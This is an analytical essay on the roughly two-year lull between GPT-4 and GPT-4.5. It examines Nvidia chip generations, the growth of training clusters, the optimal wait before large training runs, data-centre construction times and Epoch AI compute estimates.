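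The "2.5 to 3 years" that people quote as normal is based on this one gap of 34 months, not all of which would have to recur in later gaps. The first ten months may have reflected OpenAI's priorities as much as its hardware. Building the cluster, testing it and training GPT-4 then took about 17 months, and OpenAI spent the last seven testing the finished model.

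## Nvidia's accelerator generations: A100, H100 and Blackwell

Nvidia's two-year chip cycle is about as long as the lull after GPT-4, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other. Each recent generation of chips was only 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast as the one before, far short of the tenfold and hundredfold steps in compute between OpenAI's version numbers. More than half of the growth in the largest training clusters came from adding chips, which took longer than the announcement dates suggest.

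### Dates and speeds

The speeds below are for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training large models in these years.

| Chip | Announced | First volume shipments | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | First cluster of about 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 10 May 2017 | Third quarter of 2017 | 0.12 × 10¹⁵ | None known |
| A100 | 14 May 2020 | May 2020 | 0.31 × 10¹⁵ | None known |
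| H100 | 22 March 2022 | October 2022 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | About September 2024 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 18 March 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | By summer 2026 |
| Rubin | 5 January 2026 | August to October 2026 | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | None known |

The last column is the least certain. The H100 date refers to Colossus, a cluster in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Musk announced in early September 2024 that it was running with 100,000 H100s. Nobody has published an exact date for Blackwell, but OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs before releasing it in September 2026, so a cluster of that size existed by that summer. Another company may well have had one earlier.

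A Rubin cluster of this size is unlikely because the chip is so new, although Nvidia has probably shipped enough chips for one. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. Even at $100,000 per chip, that would pay for 200,000 chips. But Nvidia sold those chips to many customers, who still have to install and connect them.

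Nvidia's announcements also contain much larger speed gains than the ones in the table. Nvidia (2022) advertised the H100 as up to 9 times faster than the A100 for training and up to 30 times faster for running finished language models. The same document puts the gain at 16-bit precision at 3.2 times, and it shows where that came from. The H100 has 22% more processing units, each does twice as much per clock tick, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast:

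1.22 × 2 × 1.3 ≈ 3.2

Switching to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, doubles this to about 6. Some of Nvidia's larger multiples also depend on a faster network between the chips.

Sparsity also causes confusion. This technique skips half of the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. It doubles the advertised speed, but developers rarely use it to train large models. Nvidia's specifications for the GB200, the main Blackwell product for large clusters, list 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with sparsity for a module with two GPUs, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. Without sparsity, the figure is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU, which SemiAnalysis also gives.

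Even this smaller gain came largely from using more silicon. Nvidia built each Blackwell GPU from two pieces, both about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, and connected them to work as one chip (Nvidia, 2024). Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 and is 2.5 times as fast. The H100, by contrast, was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 with only about 1.5 times as many transistors. Whether a gain counts as faster chips or more chips therefore depends partly on how much silicon Nvidia puts in one package.

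The choice of precision matters most for Rubin. At 16 bits it is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell, but at 8 bits Nvidia lists its speed as 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 3.5 times Blackwell's. A developer that trains at 8 bits therefore gains much more from Rubin than the table shows.

### How long each generation lasted

Measured by announcements, the "every two years" rule holds well from the A100 onwards. It holds less well for shipments.

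| From one chip to the next | Months between announcements | Months between first shipments | Gain in 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 36 | About 33 | 2.6 times |
| A100 to H100 | 22 | 29 | 3.2 times |
| H100 to Blackwell | 24 | About 26 | 2.5 times |
| Blackwell to Rubin | 22 | About 21 | 1.6 times |

The two measures differ because Nvidia now announces chips earlier in their development. Nvidia was already shipping the A100 on the day it announced the chip (Nvidia, 2020). The H100 was due in the third quarter of 2022 but missed that date, and the first systems were expected to ship in October, seven months after the announcement (Smith, 2022, *NVIDIA: H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production*). Customers who wanted Nvidia's own complete H100 machines had to wait until 2023.

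When Nvidia says a chip is in "full production", that does not reliably mean customers can get it. For the A100, it meant that customers were receiving chips. But in January 2026, Nvidia (2026) described Rubin as in full production while promising products only for the second half of the year. ServeTheHome (2026), a site that reviews server hardware, noted at the time that Rubin was not yet shipping and that production would not start ramping up until the second half.

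The first cluster of 100,000 H100s appeared about 30 months after Nvidia announced the chip and 23 months after the first shipments. Nvidia announced Blackwell almost six months before the cluster appeared. Anyone who dated the H100 era from the chip's announcement in March 2022 would have expected very large H100 training runs well before any company could do them.

### The H100 shortage and the Blackwell delay

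Much of this wait came from a shortage. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first H100 systems were due, and demand soon exceeded what Nvidia's suppliers could make. The H100 needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that the company could meet only about 80% of demand for this packaging, and he expected the shortage to last about 18 months. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI still named advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the limits on the supply of AI chips.

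A large training cluster in 2023 had perhaps 30,000 H100s. That would make it about four times as fast as the cluster that trained GPT-4, short of a tenfold increase. The shortage doesn't prove that OpenAI couldn't get more, since its partner Microsoft was one of Nvidia's largest customers. But for the first year or more, you couldn't infer much from the existence of a faster chip about how many any one company could assemble.

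When Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, it promised products "later this year". In August it told investors that too few of the chips were coming out usable, so it had changed one of the masks, the templates used to print circuits on silicon. It moved the start of volume production to the quarter running from November 2024 to January 2025, and sold about $11 billion of Blackwell products in that quarter.

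Press reports in August 2024 put the delay at three months or more. Customers then needed more time to get the hardware working. The GB200 comes in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs, which did not come online in large numbers until around mid-2025, about 15 months after the announcement. The production problem came too late to explain most of the lull. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 around September 2024, before it could have had Blackwell in volume even on the original schedule.

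### Yearly releases

When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of an "annual cadence" of new AI supercomputers. Nvidia's yearly releases include improved versions of existing chips as well as new generations, so this cadence would not necessarily double the pace of AI models, even if chip generations set that pace. The H200, which followed the H100, and the GB300, which followed the GB200, mainly added memory and left 16-bit speed about the same. More memory helps with serving large models to users and can improve utilisation in training, but it does not raise the peak speed in the formula for training compute.

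New generations still arrive about two years apart, at least when counted from their formal launches. Rubin's date is debatable because Nvidia had already shown it at its 2025 conference, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* (2026). Customers would get the chips no sooner, but counting from that event would shorten the interval after Blackwell from 22 months to 12.

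From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 33-fold in a little under nine years, or about 1.5-fold a year. Releasing chips more often at the same annual rate of improvement would make each step smaller, but it would not bring a hundredfold increase any sooner.

### Growth of the largest training clusters

A cluster's speed depends on the number of chips as well as the speed of each chip. The table gives a rough series showing how the two combined in the largest training systems. The final column is the compute ceiling, which is the largest training run that a cluster could finish in 90 days, assuming 35% utilisation.

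| Year | Cluster | Peak speed per chip | Peak speed of cluster | Compute ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 (planned) | 400,000 Blackwell GPUs | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The first row is the cluster that reportedly trained GPT-4. The last is the site in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe and the cloud company Oracle planned for OpenAI. Each step splits into faster chips and more chips:

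- 2022 to 2024: 3.3 times faster × 4.2 times as many ≈ 14 times
- 2024 to 2026: 2.5 times faster × 4 times as many = 10 times

Over the four years, cluster speed rises about 140-fold, or about 12-fold every two years. Faster chips contribute a factor of 8.3 and more chips a factor of 17. The larger factor, the number of chips, depends on money, suppliers and buildings rather than on Nvidia's design schedule.

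The largest model in a given year will usually fall below the ceiling, because companies rarely give a whole cluster to one run for three months and a model comes out some time after its training ends. So Josh You could be right to expect no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, even though a 2026 cluster could in principle do three times as much.

### Is twelvefold growth right?

The series has only three data points, one of them a plan, so it is weak evidence for a growth rate. In Pilz and colleagues' data on AI supercomputers, the speed of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. That is 6.3-fold growth every two years, about half the rate in the series.

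The disagreement is mostly about how fast the number of chips grows. Pilz and colleagues found that faster chips and more chips each improved the performance of leading systems 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.6-fold every two years. In the series, chip speed grows at a similar rate, 2.9-fold every two years, but the number of chips grows about fourfold in the same time.

Part of the explanation is the choice of starting point. GPT-4's cluster was large for a company's training system, but the US government's Frontier supercomputer was faster in 2022. Frontier had nearly 38,000 AMD accelerators with a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, twice that of the GPT-4 cluster. The step from Frontier to 100,000 H100s is only sevenfold. However, GPT-4's cluster is the better starting point for a question about OpenAI, because OpenAI could not have trained its models on Frontier.

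The middle figure in the series, for 2024, is also debatable. Pilz and colleagues list Colossus at 200,000 chips, twice that figure. If all of those chips were as fast as H100s, the second step would shrink from tenfold to fivefold, but the total increase over four years would stay the same.

Rounding the dates to whole years is a more serious problem because it leaves out several months of growth. OpenAI began training GPT-4 around May 2022, and xAI's 100,000 H100s were running around September 2024, 28 months later. If the Abilene site reaches its full size only at the end of 2026, the series covers about 55 months instead of 48. The rate would then be 8.6-fold every two years, closer to the midpoint between the two estimates.

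The higher rate fits better with the growth in training compute. Growth of 12-fold every two years is about 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that training runs have also become about 20% longer each year since 2010. Together these would make training compute grow by 3.5 × 1.2 ≈ 4.2-fold a year, close to the 4.1-fold that Pilz and colleagues cite for the most notable models. With their own figure for supercomputers, the same calculation gives only about threefold. But developers could have made up the difference by using a larger share of each machine, so the match is at most weak evidence for the higher rate.

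### Chip cycles and cluster cycles

People who call the lull a normal hardware cycle can mean that developers have to wait for a new generation of chips to train large new models, or that they have to wait for a much bigger cluster, whichever chips it contains. These two explanations imply very different waiting times.

| Source of growth | Growth every two years | Time for a tenfold step | Time for a hundredfold step |
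|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips alone | 2.9-fold | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| More chips alone | 4.1-fold | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| Both, in the series above | 12-fold | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Both, in the data of Pilz and colleagues | 6.3-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |

The times follow from the growth rates. At a growth rate of 12-fold every two years, for example, a hundredfold step takes 2 × log(100) ÷ log(12) ≈ 3.7 years. With the later dates for the series, it takes about 4.3 years.

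Better chips alone cannot deliver the increases in compute implied by OpenAI's naming convention at anything like the pace of its releases. A whole-number step would need more than four generations of chips, and even the tenfold step implied by "GPT-4.5" would need about two. GPT and Nvidia generations both take two or three years, but these figures don't support the claim that each GPT generation waits for the next Nvidia generation.

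Training compute does not always grow in proportion to chip speed. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is only about twice GPT-4's compute, even though the chips were more than three times as fast, because Meta used fewer chips for a shorter time than OpenAI did.

The claim about clusters is more plausible, since it allows for a long wait after a new chip comes out and explains why the shortage of 2023 mattered so much. It is also harder to refute, because companies partly choose how large their clusters are. A company that expects poor returns will order fewer chips, and outsiders can't distinguish its small cluster from one limited by supply. The growth rates show how quickly companies expanded their clusters, but the companies may have been able to expand them faster.

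These figures can still be used as a base rate. GPT-4's cluster was in use in May 2022, so by that rate a cluster ten times as fast was due between about March and November 2024.

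## Why a larger run has to wait for a new data centre

Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, explained on a podcast in December 2024, shortly after leaving the company, why a new GPT model might have to wait for new hardware. According to the translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024), he said that each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much effective compute as the one before, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more operations. Algorithms might supply a factor of 1.5 to 3, but a company had to wait for new data centres to get the rest. He said that people inside the large laboratories therefore saw the lull differently from outsiders, who had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear within months of each other and then nothing comparable, and wondered whether progress had stopped.

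He was more specific in a June 2025 interview, published as Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said a pretraining run occupies a company's whole data centre for months, and the company can't really do the next one there. OpenAI could improve its models' reasoning in six months, but a new data centre "takes years".

McGrew knew OpenAI's plans, which makes his account valuable but hard to test. In December 2024 he predicted a model with a tenfold increase before any hundredfold step, and GPT-4.5 came out two months later. But OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5 before he left, so he would have known about it. He also didn't say how many years a company should expect to wait.

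### The arithmetic of waiting

A company could in principle do a larger run on its old cluster by training for longer. GPT-4's run took about 95 days, so a run ten times as large on the same cluster would take 2.6 years, and one 100 times as large would take 26 years. If OpenAI had started the tenfold run as soon as it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the run would have ended around April 2025, after GPT-4.5 was already out.

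Five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when it is better to wait and buy a faster computer than to start a long calculation now. They wrote their paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), partly as a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

Suppose a job would take W months on today's machine, and the speed of the best available machine grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) every τ months. If you wait s months before starting, then:

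total time = s + W × e^(−s/τ)

The first term is the wait and the second is the run. Each extra month of waiting makes the machine faster by a fraction of about 1/τ, so it shortens the run by about 1/τ of its length. As long as the run would last more than τ months, this saves more than the month it costs. The best plan is therefore to wait until the run would take exactly τ months:

best wait = τ × ln(W/τ)

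Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the job would take less than τ months today, you should start at once.

The astronomers assumed that computing speed doubles every 18 months, which gives τ = 18 ÷ ln(2) ≈ 26 months. A job that would take 41 months on today's computers should therefore start a year from now and run for 26 months. It would finish after 38 months, about three months sooner than if it had started immediately.

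The largest training clusters have grown much faster than that. At 12-fold growth every two years, τ is 24 ÷ ln(12) ≈ 9.7 months. A run 100 times as large as GPT-4's has a W of about 312 months, so the best wait is 9.7 × ln(312 ÷ 9.7) ≈ 34 months, followed by a run of about 10 months. The table compares this plan with others.

| Wait (months) | Speed of the new cluster compared with GPT-4's | Length of run (months) | Total (months) |
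|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | 312 | 312 |
| 12 | 3.5 times | 90 | 102 |
| 24 | 12 times | 26 | 50 |
| 34 | 32 times | 10 | 43 |
| 45 | 100 times | 3 | 48 |

For a run 10 times as large as GPT-4's, the best plan is to wait 11 months and run for 10.

These results depend heavily on the growth rate. If clusters grow only 6.3-fold every two years, as Pilz and colleagues found, a hundredfold run takes 54 months in total. If a company used faster chips but never more of them, the run would take 82 months in total. A more recent estimate is close to the higher rate. On its page *AI data centers*, Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which gives a τ of about 10 months, though most of that growth came after the lull.

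The comparison with the astronomers is also limited because they had a fixed budget and could rely on chip makers to improve the hardware while they waited. Training clusters grow mostly because companies buy more chips, so somebody has to order and pay for the larger machine.

The industry fell behind this schedule. GPT-4's cluster was in use by May 2022, so the best plan would have been to start a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's around March 2025 and finish it around the end of that year. Josh You forecasts that even a run half that size will not come before 2027.

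### Why real runs are shorter

A run of 10 months would be about three times as long as GPT-4's. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) examines how long a run should last if a developer has to finish a model by a fixed deadline and wants as much compute per dollar as possible. Starting later gives the developer better hardware but less time for training.

The best length for a run is 1/g, which is the same as τ. Here g is the rate of improvement per year. If several things improve at once, their rates add, so the best run is shorter.

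| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Chips, in speed per dollar | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |

Budgets matter less if the developer can add new chips during the run, because it can start early and still put later funding into the same model. With that option, Sevilla and colleagues get 10.2 months when all three improve.

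Epoch AI later updated the calculation with newer growth rates, and now estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing speed per dollar 1.35-fold. Leaving budgets out, it puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14.

These figures are upper limits, and the largest runs have been approaching them. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which would bring it to the limit around 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once developers can no longer lengthen their runs, they will need to expand their clusters faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

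One reason to stay well below the limit is that a shorter run finishes only a little later. In the waiting table above, a three-month run finishes about four months later than a ten-month run, but the developer can settle its design 11 months later, with newer algorithms, and uses the cluster for much less time.

Long runs are also difficult to keep going. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook for OPT, a Meta language model, whose engineers could not train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 servers because so much of the hardware failed. Glenn Lockwood, who used to design training clusters at Microsoft, writes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that specialists have to watch a large run around the clock, and that the run often uses chips nobody has used at scale before. A run can also go irreversibly wrong after weeks of apparently normal training, and it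 is much cheaper to find this out after a few hours.

Lockwood concluded from data on about two dozen recent training runs that developers now prefer runs of hours or days. Most of the sampled runs produced medium-sized models, so they are weak evidence about the largest ones.

Shorter runs increase the need for a new cluster. To train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in three months, a developer needs a machine 100 times as fast as GPT-4's, rather than the 32 times that would be enough for a longer run. For a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, the shorter run doubles the wait from 11 months to 22.

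### How long a new site takes

Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a well-documented example. According to the local broadcaster WTMJ (2023), the land sale had been in progress since autumn 2022, and Microsoft expected to break ground by June 2024. Local officials announced on 25 May 2023 that Microsoft had completed its purchase of the 315 acres (FOX6 News, *Microsoft's Foxconn Mount Pleasant land purchase completed*).

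Workers began bringing equipment online in April 2026, and the data centre was fully operational by June, according to *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026). The first equipment was therefore working 35 months after the purchase, and the whole data centre after 37 months.

Building took up only part of this time. When Microsoft bought the land, it planned a $1 billion campus. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI forecast that the completed Fairwater site would cost more than $100 billion. Microsoft must have changed its plans a great deal after the purchase, and a company that knew what it wanted from the start could probably have moved faster.

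OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate programme, went up faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its construction time at around two years. A satellite image from September 2025 showed two buildings that were probably already running. Epoch AI expected the site to reach one gigawatt of power in July 2026, enough for about a million American homes. OpenAI could therefore use part of the site many months before the rest was ready.

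Among the large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for its second Memphis-area site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI starts counting when it can see land clearing or construction, so these figures leave out the time a company spends finding and buying a site. They include the time to install the racks, power and network once a building has a roof, which is typically 150 days.

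Securing enough electricity can add further delay. Epoch AI estimates that a company willing to pay for new power stations would need to plan three to five years ahead.

So McGrew was right that a very large new data centre takes years, but a tenfold step after GPT-4 didn't require a site as large as Fairwater or Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The 80,000 or so H100s needed for a tenfold step would draw about 136 megawatts, less than a seventh of a gigawatt. A company might find that much power at a site it already owns and have to wait only for the chips.

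Long construction times don't necessarily cause long gaps between models, because companies can build several data centres at once. If a company orders a bigger one every year, it will open a bigger one every year, even if each takes three years to build. When Microsoft opened its first data centre in Mount Pleasant, it was already building a second next to it, due by 2028.

A three-year construction time therefore explains a gap only if nobody ordered the next machine early enough. This may well have happened with GPT-4's successor. Lockwood says the race to build much bigger training clusters began with GPT-4's release in March 2023, when its success persuaded companies that such clusters were worth billions of dollars. If he is right, the wait that followed was partly due to companies' caution before they saw GPT-4.

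### Ways to shorten the wait

A developer can get some of its extra compute from sources other than a single new building. If it finds a factor of k elsewhere, the best wait falls by τ × ln(k). At the higher growth rate, a factor of 2 shortens the wait by about 7 months and a factor of 3 by about 11.

A company can split a run between several sites. Epoch AI thinks Google probably did this for Gemini Ultra, and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. The size of the run then depends on how many chips the company can spare in total rather than on the size of its largest building. A company with three equal clusters could save 11 months this way, but only if it stopped using them for everything else.

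The sites need very fast connections because they must repeatedly combine their updates to the model. Epoch AI expects connecting them to be less of an obstacle than finding enough power. According to Lockwood, Microsoft is building several Fairwater sites with the stated aim of training models across them. McGrew's claim therefore holds better for a company's total capacity than for any single data centre.

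Better algorithms are the other main option. McGrew's factor of 1.5 to 3 would save 4 to 11 months, but other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates, about threefold and fourfold a year.

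Algorithms improving threefold a year would improve more than 20-fold over a 34-month wait. McGrew may have been thinking of a single improvement rather than all those that accumulate over a generation. The measured rate is also very uncertain, since Ho and colleagues give a range of 2 to 22 months for the halving time.

If the threefold rate is right, a developer that wants 100 times the effective compute of GPT-4 should wait only about 21 months and then train for 5. But its run would use far less than 100 times GPT-4's number of operations. Better algorithms can therefore bring a better model sooner while giving the company less reason to pay for a larger run, which could prolong a lull in training compute.

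OpenAI could also make progress without a new data centre by using reinforcement learning. McGrew said that o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, was by various measures equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4. The comparison is loose because much of the extra compute goes into answering questions rather than training.

Lockwood draws a stronger conclusion from the success of reasoning models. He argued in May 2026 that AI developers no longer need giant training clusters, and that companies keep building them mostly because they have already spent so much on them. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run so far, so at least one developer still thought a bigger run was worth the money.

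## From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5: the two-year lull

The lull lasted 23 months if it ended with the first much larger training run, and at least six months longer if we judge by the best-performing models. No company had the hardware in that period for a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's, and a run 10 times the size became practical only in 2024. But developers could have reached about five times GPT-4's compute before then, and most stopped at about twice.

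### Two ways to date the end

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute of some well-known models from the period. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 times | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 times | Benchmark scores |
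| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 times | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 times | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 times | Published size and data |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 times | Hardware and company statements |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 times | Company remarks on cost |

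The lull ended in February 2025, measured by the size of the largest training run. Grok-3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the data used for Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later that month. Epoch AI estimates from benchmarks that GPT-4.5 used three times GPT-4's compute, but Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to the model, wrote that it used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute (quoted in Willison, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*).

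Training compute for the largest models did not grow steadily after that. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than Grok-3.

Measured by the best models in use, the lull lasted until at least September 2025. Epoch AI says leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the largest runs were supposed to be growing fivefold a year. It explains that the models with the most compute were not always the best, citing Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly beat its rivals. The example is a little awkward because Epoch AI says Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but elsewhere gives a preliminary figure of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.5 times GPT-4's.

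Several of these figures could easily be off by a factor of two, because Epoch AI estimated them from test scores. The figure for Llama 3.1 is the most reliable, because Meta published the information needed to calculate it.

For a question about chips, the size of the largest training run is a better measure than the best model in use, which depends on business decisions as well as hardware. A company with plenty of chips can still decide to sell a small model.

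### The largest run that anyone could have done

Until 2024, the largest training clusters had about 30,000 H100s. The table shows the maximum compute for a cluster of that size and for later ones, assuming 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| Cluster | Three-month run (FLOP) | Four-month run (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 H100s (2023) | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 4 to 5 times |
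| 100,000 H100s (September 2024) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 13 to 17 times |
| 200,000 H100-class chips (early 2025) | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 26 to 35 times |

A developer could raise these figures by training with 8-bit numbers. Patel and Nishball (2024) calculated in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, a SemiAnalysis report, that 100,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days that way, which is 29 times GPT-4's training compute. Even 200,000 chips running at 8 bits for four months would reach only about 70 times GPT-4's compute.

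A hundredfold run was therefore out of reach. xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, would have needed about 350 days at 16-bit precision. Finishing in three months would have required roughly 770,000 H100s, close to Josh You's estimate. Patel and Nishball put the servers for a 100,000-chip cluster at more than $4 billion and its power draw at over 150 megawatts, so a 770,000-chip cluster would have cost at least $31 billion and drawn more than 1.1 gigawatts. In June 2024, they wrote that no single data centre building had room for even a new 150-megawatt installation.

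Google is the hardest company to rule out, because it designs its own chips and does not publish how many it has. But even if Google had spread a training run over several sites, it would have needed the equivalent of 770,000 H100s that were not busy with other work, and there is no sign that it had them.

Money alone was less of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. At $3 per chip-hour, this would buy 1.7 billion chip-hours. On H100s at 35% utilisation, that comes to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times GPT-4's training compute. But this spending was spread over a whole year, so OpenAI would have had to put every research chip into a single 12-month run and do no experiments, not even the ones it needed to plan the run.

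A training run with ten times GPT-4's compute would have taken about seven and a half months on 30,000 H100s. A developer that started in January 2024 would have finished in August, about a month before Epoch AI thinks OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5. OpenAI seems to have lost very little time by waiting for more chips.

### Why rivals only caught up

In 2023 and 2024, several companies reached GPT-4's level, but none got far beyond it. People who thought scaling had stalled saw this as evidence that the companies had all reached the same limit.

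The compute ceiling suggests a more mundane explanation for why the leading models ended up close together. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI was the only company known to have trained a language model at that scale. Its rivals had to assemble comparable clusters and learn how to use them, which took time no matter how much they spent. By the time they had done so, the largest available clusters allowed only about five times GPT-4's compute.

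Patel and Nishball argued along these lines in June 2024. They agreed that AI abilities had largely stagnated since GPT-4, but attributed this to the lack of any much larger training run rather than to poor returns from scaling. Some models trained with at least as much compute as GPT-4 were no better, which they blamed on inferior designs at Google, Nvidia and Meta. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token and so performs better for the same compute.

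If chips were the limit, much larger models should have appeared soon after the first clusters of 100,000 H100s, and they did. xAI had Colossus running by early September 2024 and released Grok-3 five and a half months later. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need five months to do that, leaving about two weeks for everything else. Unless the estimate is too high, xAI probably used 8-bit arithmetic or added chips during the run.

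*Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article on the release, described the model as a sign that more training compute was still a viable way to build better AI. This is only modest evidence about pretraining, because the Grok-3 family included reasoning models, which also benefit from extra post-training.

The catch-up argument works better for OpenAI's rivals than for OpenAI, which had a head start. Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had been able to greatly increase the compute used for a single model, but they also noted that OpenAI had obtained more compute and put most of it into smaller, cheaper models. At least part of OpenAI's lull was therefore a choice.

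### How OpenAI planned GPT-4.5

In April 2025, OpenAI published "Pre-Training GPT-4.5", a talk with three people who had built the model. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, one of the three said the project had begun about two years earlier, when the team already knew a big new cluster was coming. The team then prepared for about a year before the final run.

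This would mean that planning started around spring 2023 and training around spring 2024. Other evidence fits these dates. Thompson records that in late 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Financial Times he could not say what the next model would do "until we go train that model". Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that OpenAI had only recently started training its next tier of model, and Epoch AI independently guessed that training started in May.

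The schedule looks very similar to GPT-4's.

| Stage | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning begins | About March 2021 | About spring 2023 |
| Most training data ends | September 2021 | October 2023 |
| Final run begins | About May 2022 | About May 2024 |
| Final run ends | August 2022 | About September 2024 |
| Release | March 2023 | February 2025 |

The October 2023 date comes from *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, which gives it as the model's knowledge cutoff. Both projects took about two years from the start of planning to release, including a little over a year of preparation. The gap before GPT-4 was 11 months longer mainly because OpenAI started planning GPT-4 about ten months after releasing GPT-3, but started on GPT-4.5 almost as soon as GPT-4 was out.

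Two projects are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that one should expect a gap of about two years when OpenAI starts the next big model immediately. The early start also complicates Lockwood's view that GPT-4's success set off the race for bigger clusters. If OpenAI knew in spring 2023 that a large cluster was coming, somebody had probably ordered it before GPT-4's release or very soon after.

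That cluster still wasn't big enough. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the talk (quoted by Lockwood) that no single cluster had the compute the team needed, so they trained across several. The team also had to change how its software tracked the state of the run, because the system it used for GPT-4 could not have handled GPT-4.5.

According to the notes, the aim was a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4. Nobody can measure that directly, so Karpathy's statement about pretraining compute is a better basis for the tenfold figure.

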